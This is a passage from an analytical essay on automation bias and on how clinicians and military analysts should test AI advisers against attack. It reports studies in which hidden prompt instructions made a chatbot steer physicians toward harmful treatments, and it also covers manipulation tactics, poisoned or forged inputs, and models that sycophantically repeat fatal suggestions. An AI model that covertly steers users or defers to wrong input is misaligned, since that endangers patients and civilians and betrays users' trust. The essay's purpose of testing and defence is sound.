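A clinician can write a plan and ask the AI to criticise it, instead of asking the AI for a recommendation. Everett and colleagues built this into their system, which listed each diagnosis, who had proposed it, and the evidence for and against. After reviewing the AI's comments, clinicians improved their diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues used the same written cases but an ordinary chat window, and found almost no benefit from GPT-4. The critique may explain the difference, but the physicians in Everett's trial also had more experience with chatbots, and no group used the system without the critique.

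An attacker can also do less harm through a critic than through an adviser, because a critic can raise false objections or omit true ones but doesn't set the plan. However, a critic tends to agree, which Everett and colleagues attribute to training on ratings from people, who tend to prefer flattering answers. A hospital could require the critic to include the best evidence against the plan, and have a program reject any answer that lacks it. Such a check would have helped in the trial, where the AI left out the joint analysis in 10% of the cases in which the clinician went first.

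Confidence cues try to direct the user's attention to the doubtful cases. The strongest evidence comes from a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. It resembles Qazi and colleagues' trial: 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases, and ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations contained serious deliberate errors in three of them. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two cues:

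- ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set expectations
- an accuracy score for the recommendation in front of them, shown with a traffic light and averaged from three models of different families

The group with the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be slight or very large. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one worked. The traffic light may have helped by adding the assessments of three more models rather than by making anyone think harder. That is still a benefit, but if an intruder has altered the record that all three models read, the light may well still be green.

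A reassuring cue can also do harm. Jackson and colleagues' review includes two studies of displaying the AI's certainty. One found that the display improved diagnosis overall, but that clinicians did worse when the AI conveyed high certainty. There is some evidence that a plain warning helps. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 175 students sorted imaginary tissue samples with help from an AI. The warning made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias, but students with nothing at stake aren't much like doctors.

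Two other ideas have less evidence behind them. Gaube and colleagues suggest giving advice only when the user asks for it, since people tend to discount advice they have chosen to seek. But the physicians in Pakistan consulted ChatGPT voluntarily, and its errors still misled them. The other idea is for the software to make the user wait before accepting a recommendation. None of these trials isolates the effect of such a pause. It gives people time to check, but a tired radiologist can wait without checking anything. A pause is more likely to help if the user has to do something specific during it, such as opening the original scan or entering the date of the kidney test.

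### Training and workload

In the mammography experiment, the software's first ten suggestions were all correct, so the radiologists learned that it was reliable shortly before it started making errors. Months of ordinary use of a good adviser have the same effect. Gaube and colleagues propose instead a practice phase with selected cases that show where the system is strong and where it fails. This is plausible because studies of automation have found that people make more over-reliance errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

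Training of this kind should tell people which recommendations were wrong. The drug experiment suggests that they won't reliably work this out from outcomes, even when they see each one immediately. Planted errors belong in simulations or closed cases, where nobody can act on them. It is unknown whether the resulting caution lasts or fades after a few months of good advice.

People also need practice without the adviser. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. In procedures done without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% during the three months afterwards. A change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, they would be worse at catching growths the AI misses and at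 working without it after an attack.

Anyone setting workload limits has to consider that hospitals often buy the software to save time. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (2024), radiologists took 13 seconds per examination with AI and 21 without. They raised fewer false alarms with AI, but their sensitivity fell by 7%. But in MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening in almost 106,000 women, AI support cut the reading workload by 44% and radiologists found more cancers.

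A limit is easier to enforce as a number. If a proper review of a target takes 30 minutes and a reviewer can work on reviews for six hours a day, the 342 strikes a day in Iran would have needed about 29 reviewers, and the more than 1,000 targets on the first day at least 84. A commander with fewer reviewers has to strike more slowly, start the reviews earlier or decide openly which targets go without one. Without a stated limit, the reviewers make that decision themselves by spending less time on each target.

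### What carries over to a headquarters

The largest experiment with a military task used civilians. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft. Participants gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore increase overreliance if it gives people confidence in the software without showing them how it fails.

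In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets' trust in the AI matched its reliability better than did the trust of 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. Military training may be the reason, but the researchers say they can't prove it. The civilians had also answered at least two years earlier, when fewer people had used a chatbot, which could explain some of the difference.

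Results from cadets, or from a survey with a median time of 12 minutes, may not hold for serving officers in a wartime headquarters. Kahn and colleagues describe behavioural research on automation bias in armed forces as limited, and no published experiment appears to have given serving officers wrong targeting advice under realistic pressure. Both aircraft experiments may also understate how much analysts rely on a system like Maven, because participants made their own judgement before seeing the advice, whereas Maven draws its yellow box before the analyst has looked.

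That leaves the clinical results, and time pressure is the clearest reason for caution in applying them to fast targeting. Everett and colleagues' clinicians spent ten to twelve minutes on a case. In one study reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, a time limit made unaided clinicians less accurate, and those with AI made up the loss by relying on it. That reliance helps when the AI is right, but a hurried person has little else to fall back on when it is wrong. Over-reliance in fast targeting is therefore probably worse than the clinical figures suggest.

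Rank is harder to allow for. The doctors in these trials answered alone and could change their minds without consequence. An analyst who doubts a target has to object to a recommendation that a senior officer may already have endorsed. Jackson and colleagues found that less confident clinicians were more likely to switch to the AI's answer, and a junior analyst may be even less confident when the AI and a senior officer agree. It would help to have analysts record their judgement before they see anyone else's, and to let any of them put a target on hold, but neither measure has been tested in a military trial.

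Junior staff are also the most easily misled. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), software marked aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, where there were none. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these cases normal without the software but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers didn't change at all. The study had only nine readers, but the pattern matches the mammography results. If junior analysts read most of an army's images, figures for senior radiologists will understate how often wrong advice misleads the analysts.

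Fatigue may matter as much as any of this. Most of the diagnostic trials lasted about an hour, while a targeting cell works through the night for weeks. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, argues that stress and short deadlines make decisions made with AI less reliable, but offers no experimental evidence. People do become less vigilant when they are tired or interrupted. An army would have to measure for itself how much more often a tired officer accepts a wrong target.

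### Rejecting good advice

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement instead. In Iraq in 2003, by contrast, American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people, which Horowitz and Kahn attribute partly to errors in the automated identification of aircraft and partly to a practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. A rule telling crews to trust the machine less might have prevented the Patriot accidents, but it would not have helped aboard the Vincennes.

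Medicine has better figures on the harm from rejecting AI advice. In Goh and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, physicians who could consult it scored 76%, and physicians who couldn't scored 74%. The trial didn't establish why access to GPT-4 helped so little. The physicians may have asked poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for those without it. A clinic that refused such software would miss about 140 more cancers per 100,000 women screened, although the trial didn't measure whether finding them saves lives.

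Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's advice may add to this problem. Jackson and colleagues cite deployments in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their initial judgement, so the software changed nothing for patients. The British radiologists who dismissed correct AI flags on chest X-rays may have made a similar mistake.

A reviewer who is suspicious of all advice can easily do more harm than good. Suppose an adviser is right in 950 cases out of 1,000, and a reviewer catches 30 of the 50 errors but also rejects 10% of the correct recommendations. If each of those rejections leads to a wrong decision, the reviewer prevents 30 errors and adds 95. To prevent more errors than they add, the reviewer would have to reject no more than about 3% of the correct advice. The acceptable rate also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Wrongly holding back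 a strike on a fixed site usually means a delay, while a strike on a school can't be undone, so a much higher rate of false rejections is acceptable for strikes on fixed sites. The same rate would be too high for a crew that may have seconds to respond to an approaching missile.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who reject an AI's advice run a greater risk of losing a malpractice suit. According to RSNA, Dratsch argues that people rely less blindly on a system when they feel accountable for their own decisions. But a doctor who expects blame only for disagreeing has a reason to accept bad advice. Software that requires a written reason for every rejection but none for acceptance creates the same incentive. A hospital can counter this by also asking doctors for a one-line reason when they accept high-risk advice,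 and by not counting "the AI recommended it" as a reason.

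## Testing people and AI together before relying on them

Any of these arrangements can help with one adviser and backfire with another, so a hospital or an army has to test its own people together with its own adviser. Suppose a model answers 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrongly, and a doctor working alone answers 100 wrongly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 5 questions, only the model on 45, and only the doctor on 95. With the model's advice, the doctor would make 5 errors if they always chose correctly when the two disagreed, but 145 if they always chose wrongly, nearly three times as many as the model alone. Testing the doctor and the model separately would give the same scores in both cases, so the hospital has to count errors in the final decisions to find out how well they work together.

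### When an attack on the model reaches the decision

Fan and colleagues apply this reasoning to security. They call an attack that fools the model "only halfway successful", because a person may still catch it, and conclude that tests of the model alone overstate the damage. Such tests can also understate the damage. An attack on the display does not change the model's score, and in the CT-GAN experiment forged scans fooled the radiologists as well as the AI.

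In Fan and colleagues' simulation, a user works through ten tasks with advice from an AI. The user follows the AI while their trust in it is above a threshold, and switches to their own judgement when bad answers push trust below it. The user is right 90% of the time and the AI 80%. Two well-spaced attacks did the most damage because trust recovered between them, while more frequent attacks led the user to ignore the AI.

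That pattern depends on the person being more accurate than the AI. The paper's simplified formulas give the expected number of wrong decisions in ten tasks if one attack destroys the user's trust for good. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with a better AI:

| | AI wrong 20% of the time | AI wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Attack on the first task | 1.9 | 1.9 |
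| Attack on the last task | 2.8 | 1.45 |

An early attack on the weaker AI helps the user slightly by ending their reliance on it. But attacking the better AI early does more harm than attacking it later, because the user then goes without good advice for nine tasks. An enemy who wants a headquarters to abandon a good AI might therefore attack early and make sure that people notice.

The simulated user also gets feedback on every task, whereas a radiologist who misses a cancer may not hear about it for months. Without feedback, trust never falls and each further attack causes another wrong decision. A realistic test should therefore vary the timing of the attacks and give participants no more feedback than they would get at work.

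### A test plan

Suppose an oncology department wants to test the language model that advises on treatment. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose the attacks.** The testers take the highest-scoring links from the department's threat model and build each attack with the access a real attacker would have. They might plant a false claim about cisplatin in a letter, replay an old kidney result, or do both to the same patient.
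2. **Recruit real users.** The testers need the people who will use the adviser, including junior and night staff, under their normal workload. Volunteers who like AI may behave differently.
3. **Prepare three versions of each case.** One has no adviser, one has an honest adviser and one has a corrupted adviser. A computer randomly picks the version each person gets, and nobody sees the same case twice.
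4. **Hide which is which.** Participants know that some advice may be wrong, but not where or how often. The experts who score the decisions don't know which version produced them.
5. **Record four things.** These are harmful decisions, correct decisions, the time taken, and whether anyone reported a problem.
6. **Set the pass mark in advance.** Otherwise a department that has already bought the software will be tempted to find the result acceptable.

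Testers can measure performance with seeded cases, which have known right answers and are mixed into real or simulated work. Comparing how people perform with an uncorrupted AI adviser and with no adviser shows whether the adviser is worth having. Testing them with a corrupted adviser as well shows how many errors the attack adds to those they would have made with no adviser.

Using several measures also makes it harder for a team to score well on one by doing badly on another. A team could avoid every harmful treatment by rejecting all advice, but it would then make fewer correct decisions. It could also catch every attack by spending an hour on each patient, but no clinic could keep that up. Reports matter because overriding bad advice protects only the current patient, while reporting it also gives the hospital a chance to protect later ones.

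*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* used several of these methods. The AI ran in the background even when the doctor couldn't see it, so the researchers could count how often unaided doctors made the same mistakes. Three family physicians scored the diagnoses without knowing whether the doctor had seen the AI's suggestions, and their scores agreed closely. The researchers read the transcripts and found 16 consultations out of 260 where the simulated patient strayed from its role. Leaving these out barely changed the result. Consultations took 11% longer with the AI.

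In the same study, the result depended heavily on which outcome was measured. With AI, doctors were 12 percentage points more likely to include the right diagnosis in a list of up to three. For the diagnosis they put first, the gain was about 9 points and could have been due to chance. The AI also seemed to help greatly on the hardest cases and do slight harm on the easiest, but the researchers had defined difficulty by how badly the unaided doctors did, so luck in those doctors' results would produce the same pattern. Testers should grade difficulty beforehand. They should also be independent of the supplier, unlike in this study, where one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

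### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

A simulation with 38 intensive care physicians came closer to real working conditions. It took place in a room with a mannequin, a monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six simulated patients with sepsis, for 228 trials in all. The physician examined the patient and chose hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw the AI's doses and chose again. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

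The researchers wrote all the supposed AI advice. Each physician received four safe recommendations and two that were dangerously high or low. The first recommendation was always safe, to establish some trust.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% including cases where they asked for a senior or second opinion, which would probably have led to a rejection. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. A test with only unsafe advice would have missed this and given a perfect score to a physician who stopped everything. But some decisions to stop safe recommendations may have been reasonable, because doctors disagree about the right doses in sepsis and the physicians' own first choices varied widely.

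The 83% figure is probably too optimistic for a deliberate attack. The unsafe doses were extreme, and an intruder who wanted to avoid notice would choose a smaller change. The physicians also knew that nobody had yet tried the AI on live patients, which gave them a reason to be careful.

Eye-tracking glasses showed that the physicians looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 960 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) against 700 for safe advice. They appear to have noticed that something was odd. But they didn't look significantly more at the patient, the monitor or the charts, or at the AI's explanation, so many rejected the dose without going back to the independent evidence. That works when a dose is absurd, but it would be a poor way to catch an unsafe dose that looked plausible. The physicians had just examined the patient, though, and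 may have remembered the readings, which eye tracking can't show.

A test should also record the final dose, as well as whether the doctor accepted or stopped the advice, because bad advice can shift a decision without the doctor accepting it outright. The physicians changed at least one dose in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion, and they changed the dose of the blood pressure drug more after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

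In one of the two unsafe cases, the researcher playing the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Of the 38 physicians, 36 stuck to their decision and two junior ones accepted the unsafe dose. This is an inexpensive way to test an attack that combines bad advice with pressure from a colleague, and a headquarters could do the same with a higher-ranking officer applying the pressure.

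### How many decisions are enough

The simulation included 76 unsafe recommendations, and for about 6 of them (8%) the physician neither stopped the advice nor asked for help. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 16%.

Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If the true rate of harmful decisions is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, testers set this chance to 5%:

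> (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099

If there are no harmful decisions in 300 trials, the rate of harmful decisions is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a harmful decision. A single harmful decision in the 300 trials would raise the 1% limit to about 1.6%.

Decisions by the same person aren't independent, however. Some doctors check everything and others accept nearly everything, so a tenth decision from the same doctor adds less information than a first decision from a new one. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of decisions by a design effect, where m is the number of decisions per person and r is the correlation between them:

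> design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

If 60 clinicians make 10 decisions each, and decisions by the same clinician correlate at 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the 600 decisions carry as much information as about 316 independent ones. Doubling the decisions per clinician raises that number to about 414, while doubling the clinicians raises it to about 632. The original 60 clinicians can never provide the equivalent of more than 600 independent decisions, however many cases they work through.

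Giving everyone the same cases also reduces the effective sample size, and by more. Suppose all 60 clinicians see the same 10 corrupted cases, and answers to the same case also correlate at 0.1. The design effect grows to 1 + 0.9 + 59 × 0.1 = 7.8, so the 600 decisions are equivalent to only 77 independent ones. If none were harmful, we could conclude only that the rate of harmful decisions is below about 4%, rather than below 1%. The Madrid researchers partly avoided this problem by drawing each doctor's cases at random from a pool of 40.

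These counts include only corrupted cases, which have to be rare enough that participants don't expect them. If 1 case in 10 is corrupted, 600 decisions on corrupted cases require 6,000 cases in total. If each case takes about six minutes, roughly the length of the Madrid consultations, each clinician would spend ten hours on the test. A hospital could spread this over a few weeks, and hospitals that use the same adviser could share the work.

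Running 300 or 316 trials doesn't cover an attack that nobody tried, just as 10,000 clean test scans don't rule out a hidden trigger. If all 300 trials used a planted letter, they set no upper limit on the failure rate for a replayed kidney result, and 3,000 more letters wouldn't help. Dividing the 300 trials among six attacks tests a wider range but measures each attack less precisely, since no failures in 50 trials only puts an attack's failure rate below about 6%. A sensible compromise is to try many attacks briefly, then spend most of the trials on the ones that came closest to working. Testers should also keep a few attacks secret from whoever trains the staff, so that the test doesn't merely reward people for recognising last year's examples.

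### Exercises and red teams

Armies already test themselves in exercises where a red team plays the enemy and a blue team defends. A good red team looks for attacks that the planners forgot, which a larger sample size wouldn't reveal.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is trying to build a model red team for military AI through its SABER program. According to DARPA's *SABER*, attacks on AI have mostly occurred under controlled conditions, and the security risks on a battlefield "remain largely unknown". The program's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that researchers have yet to explore how an adversary could combine different attacks.

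SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan of about two years in four stages:

1. Four months of planning.
2. Nine months of exercises with unmanned ground vehicles, which set baseline scores for the red and blue teams.
3. A similar round with drones.
4. A final stage to write down the methods that worked.

The red team may attack the sensors, the data links and the surroundings as well as the model, which is the right scope for testing the whole decision path.

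SABER is still at an early stage, and DARPA doesn't appear to have published any exercise results yet. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests, so its work could run into 2028.

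SABER's results, when they come, will be of limited use to a targeting cell. Its exercises test whether autonomous vehicles and drones fail, not whether an officer accepts a machine's bad advice. Wargames between people and AI don't test this either. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes simulations in which American service members fight an AI-controlled opponent. These show how well people do against an AI, which is a different skill from judging its recommendations.

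To test an adviser like Maven, an army could have a targeting cell work several simulated nights on a copy of its usual software, cut off from weapons and live databases. A red team does nothing on most nights, but on the others it plants false posts, adds decoys to the satellite pictures or changes a target entry, using only the access a real enemy might have. Umpires who know the truth record how many protected sites the cell nominates, how many real targets it misses, how long it spends on each target, and whether anyone puts a target on hold or alerts the security staff. On one night, a senior officer could endorse a wrong target early to see whether a junior analyst objects.

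After an exercise, technicians have to delete every false entry and check that none has reached a live system. A made-up target that they miss could remain for years, as the wrong label on the school in Minab did.

### What happened in Somalia after Maven arrived

Field records cover real decisions made under pressure that no exercise can fully reproduce, but it is hard to work out what caused the results. Shabibi's November 2026 analysis for Airwars is the best public attempt to do so for Maven. It compares US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when Maven's image-recognition software reached an American base there.

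Airwars collects local and other reports of civilian harm. According to its page *US Forces in Somalia*, it calls an incident "fair" if two or more credible sources report it and the attacking force was probably or certainly active nearby, and "confirmed" if that force accepts responsibility. Airwars estimates on the same page that 91 to 167 civilians died in confirmed or fair incidents, while the US military admits to 5 deaths. Counting only the deaths the military admits would therefore leave almost none to compare.

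The article's figures, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), are below, with deaths per strike added:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

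Deaths rose threefold mostly because the number of strikes grew 2.4-fold. Deaths per strike grew by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to roughly 31 in 153, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Maven may still have contributed to the rise in deaths by increasing the number of strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster.

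Other changes could also explain the rise. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that no civilians would be hurt. A guest on Democracy Now! said the standard fell to reasonable certainty. The administration let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of contractors. The looser rule came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period already includes some strikes under it. Comparing only those nine months with the later period would be fairer, but would leave few strikes to count.

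The largest obstacle is that the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven. Shabibi acknowledges that this makes firm conclusions about AI's role almost impossible. The Pentagon could learn much more about that role by comparing strikes with and without Maven under the same rules and in the same months.

One case in the article shows why detection scores are a poor substitute for such a comparison. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said that he and his two friends, who both died, were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If he is right, people wrongly treated the vehicle as a threat, but a test of the model alone would still count the case as a success because the software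 correctly detected a vehicle.

### When to refuse or restrict an adviser

The pass mark should apply to the highest plausible rate of harm, not the rate seen in the test. If a hospital will accept harmful decisions in at most 1% of attacked cases, a test with no harmful decisions in 100 trials is not enough, because the true rate could still be 3%. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the adviser. The table lists suggested responses to other results.

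| Test result | Decision |
|---|---|
| People make more harmful decisions with the honest adviser than without it | Refuse it |
| A feasible attack regularly leads to deaths that nobody prevents | Refuse it for those decisions until a new safeguard passes the same test |
| Only junior staff follow the corrupted advice | Require a senior colleague who judges the case independently |
| People catch the errors only when they have enough time | Limit the number of cases per hour |
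| People catch the errors but don't report them | Fix the reporting route and test again |
| People can no longer do the work when the adviser is off | Restrict it until they have practised without it |
| There are too few trials to tell | Run it in the background, without showing its advice |

Refusing AI advice can also do harm, because a good adviser prevents mistakes. If an honest adviser prevents 20 harmful decisions per 1,000 cases and a corrupted one adds 300, using the adviser does more good than harm as long as attackers corrupt fewer than 1 case in 16 (20 ÷ 320 = 6.25%). Most hospitals are probably far below that rate. But the risk is higher for patients somebody wants to harm, such as a politician or a trial witness, so a hospital might use the adviser for most patients and switch it off for those few. A commander can't rely on the current rate of attacks, because an enemy may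 save them for a decisive battle.

CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their units may use an AI adviser, and that anyone who uses one in lethal operations pass an exam first. A permission might cover fixed military sites in a region where the army has tested the system, but not moving vehicles in a city. It should lapse when the model, the data feeds or the screen changes, and the team then has to repeat at least the test attacks that came closest to succeeding. Monitoring after deployment can show when performance drifts, but it shouldn't replace the first test, because patients or civilians could be harmed while staff gather that evidence.

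## Detecting an adviser that steers people, or people who steer the adviser

An AI adviser can pass every test before it goes live and start steering its users later. Anyone who can edit the operator's instructions can add a hidden aim in a sentence or two, without changing the model, and delete it before an audit. Steering is harder to catch than a wrong dose on a screen, because a conversational adviser can defend its advice and answer objections.

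### Physicians and a hidden instruction

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether experts notice when an AI is steering them. The participants were 225 physicians from 42 countries with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with serious brain conditions. They made diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases, with an AI to consult. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer the physician towards options that experts had agreed were harmful and the other towards options that they had agreed were correct.

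| | Instructed to steer towards correct options | Instructed to steer towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). Clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the adversarial version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 reported something odd, but only two physicians in the whole trial said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

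Some physicians seem to resist better than others, although years of practice don't predict which ones. The trial covered 2,485 targeted decisions, about eleven per physician, so each physician probably made five or six under each set of instructions. If every physician had faced the same independent 49% risk of making a harmful decision each time, about 97% of them would have made at least one, but only 84% did.

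Both versions of the adviser steered physicians, so the 47-point difference measures the effect of the hidden aim. It doesn't measure the harm the adversarial version added compared with no adviser, since physicians working alone might have made harmful decisions more than 2% of the time.

The cases were also simulated, with no real patients. In a real unit, a nurse or pharmacist would question some of the orders, and the patient's next blood result would show that others were wrong. But interruptions and night shifts could also cause more errors. The 49% is best read as the failure rate of the physician's judgement, which is one step in the decision path, and it can't be converted into a number of injured patients.

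The result is also limited because the instructions were deliberate. It shows what a dishonest supplier, an insider or an intruder could do with control of the prompt, but not how often an adviser would acquire a harmful aim that nobody intended. Such aims can arise by accident. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that training a model on wrong answers in one narrow field, such as bad medical advice, could make it misbehave much more broadly. The paper extends this finding to dishonesty. An accidental aim would probably be less consistent than a list of targets in a prompt, but nobody has measured its effect on physicians.

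Other physicians have resisted bad advice much better. Those in the intensive care simulation described earlier stopped 83% of unsafe doses. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 American critical care physicians worked through six complex cases, and some of the physicians received simple recommendations from an imperfect model. That group chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the model. Neither of these advisers was pursuing an aim across a conversation. Conversation may have made Barrit and colleagues' adviser so effective, but showing that would take a trial that gives physicians the same bad advice with and without a chance to discuss it.

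### Why users call a steering adviser helpful

Giving an adviser a hidden aim takes very little skill, according to an experiment in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint later published in *PNAS* in September 2026. The 233 participants considered ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a quarrel with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three bad ones. Participants rated all four, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. For one group, the model's prompt awarded it 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular bad option, 50 for another bad one and none for the good one. The second group's adviser got the same scoring plus a list of psychological tactics, and the third group's adviser was neutral.

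AI advisers with a hidden aim made participants' odds of preferring the bad option roughly five to eight times higher, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), which summarises the published version. In the scenarios about money, the share who preferred the bad option rose by as much as 38 percentage points, and in those about emotional matters by as much as 20. Yet in the financial scenarios, 86.8% of participants called the first misaligned adviser helpful and 78.9% the second, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. A hospital that surveyed its doctors about a new adviser would probably be pleased with any of these scores, so the survey could miss the steering.

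The list of tactics did not reliably increase the effect, but it seems to have made people warier about purchases. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of participants spontaneously mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the adviser had the list, compared with 13.2% when it had only the hidden aim. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 9.7% and 8.1%. An attacker therefore probably does better without the list, since an adviser with only the hidden aim does about as much damage and arouses no more suspicion.

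These choices were hypothetical, and the participants rated options instead of spending money. That matters because people's opinion of an adviser can be a poor guide to its influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to make a donation decision after talking to an AI, another person or nobody. Participants judged the AI to be more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. The physicians in Barrit and colleagues' trial did make decisions, so the trial's results are harder to dismiss on this ground.

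Warning people about a biased adviser may not help either. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty with a biased writing assistant. Their opinions shifted in the direction of its bias without their noticing. Warning them beforehand did not prevent the shift, and explaining the bias afterwards did not undo it. Clinical judgement may be harder to shift than opinions on such subjects, but a warning to staff is still a weak defence.

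### When the user's opinion moves the adviser

Doctors also influence the adviser, usually without meaning to. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The versions differed mainly in how long they reasoned. The researchers gave each version the case alone, then with notes from either an expert, whose list of possible diagnoses included the right one, or a clinician who had missed it and suggested some harmful next steps. They told the models to do their own analysis.

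With the expert's notes, the correct diagnosis appeared in the models' lists 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 versions improved. Some of that gain is copying, since the notes contained the right answer. With the mistaken notes, the correct diagnosis appeared 5.4 points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 versions. The size of the drop varied widely. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting lost none. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning, and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at the higher reasoning settings.

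The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Clinicians had graded the harmful suggestions by how much damage they could do. On average, a model repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once in 20 attempts. This figure is rough because the published percentages appear to be based on only 27 such suggestions. The doctor would see the suggestion come back as part of what looked like an independent plan.

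A model should accept valid corrections as well as resist wrong ones. When a clinician argued for a different diagnosis, GPT-4o switched to it 100% of the time if the clinician was right and the model wrong, and 97% of the time if the model was right and the clinician wrong. With reasoning, GPT-5 abandoned a correct diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but it also accepted a valid correction only 26% to 28% of the time. Oddly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a correct diagnosis more often when the clinician simply asserted a plausible alternative (73.9% of cases) than when the clinician gave reasons (42.9%).

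Newer models have the same problem, at least with reasoning switched off. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026) tested five models from March 2026 on 200 dental radiology cases. Average accuracy was 58.8% with a neutral question and 35.5% when the models were told that a specialist had favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. Their stated confidence fell much less, from 89.6% to 76.7%. After the specialist's view was added, confidence was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones, so a doctor could not have used it to tell them apart.

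A wrong idea can also arrive gradually. In *Stop Listening to Me!*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models the wrong answers to multiple-choice medical questions one at a time, over several turns, instead of all at once. On questions from the US licensing exam, this made the models keep their correct answers 16.4 percentage points less often on average. When every suggestion was wrong, how often they stuck with "none of the above" fell by 32.4 points, which matters because refusing to choose is often the safe response to a bad list.

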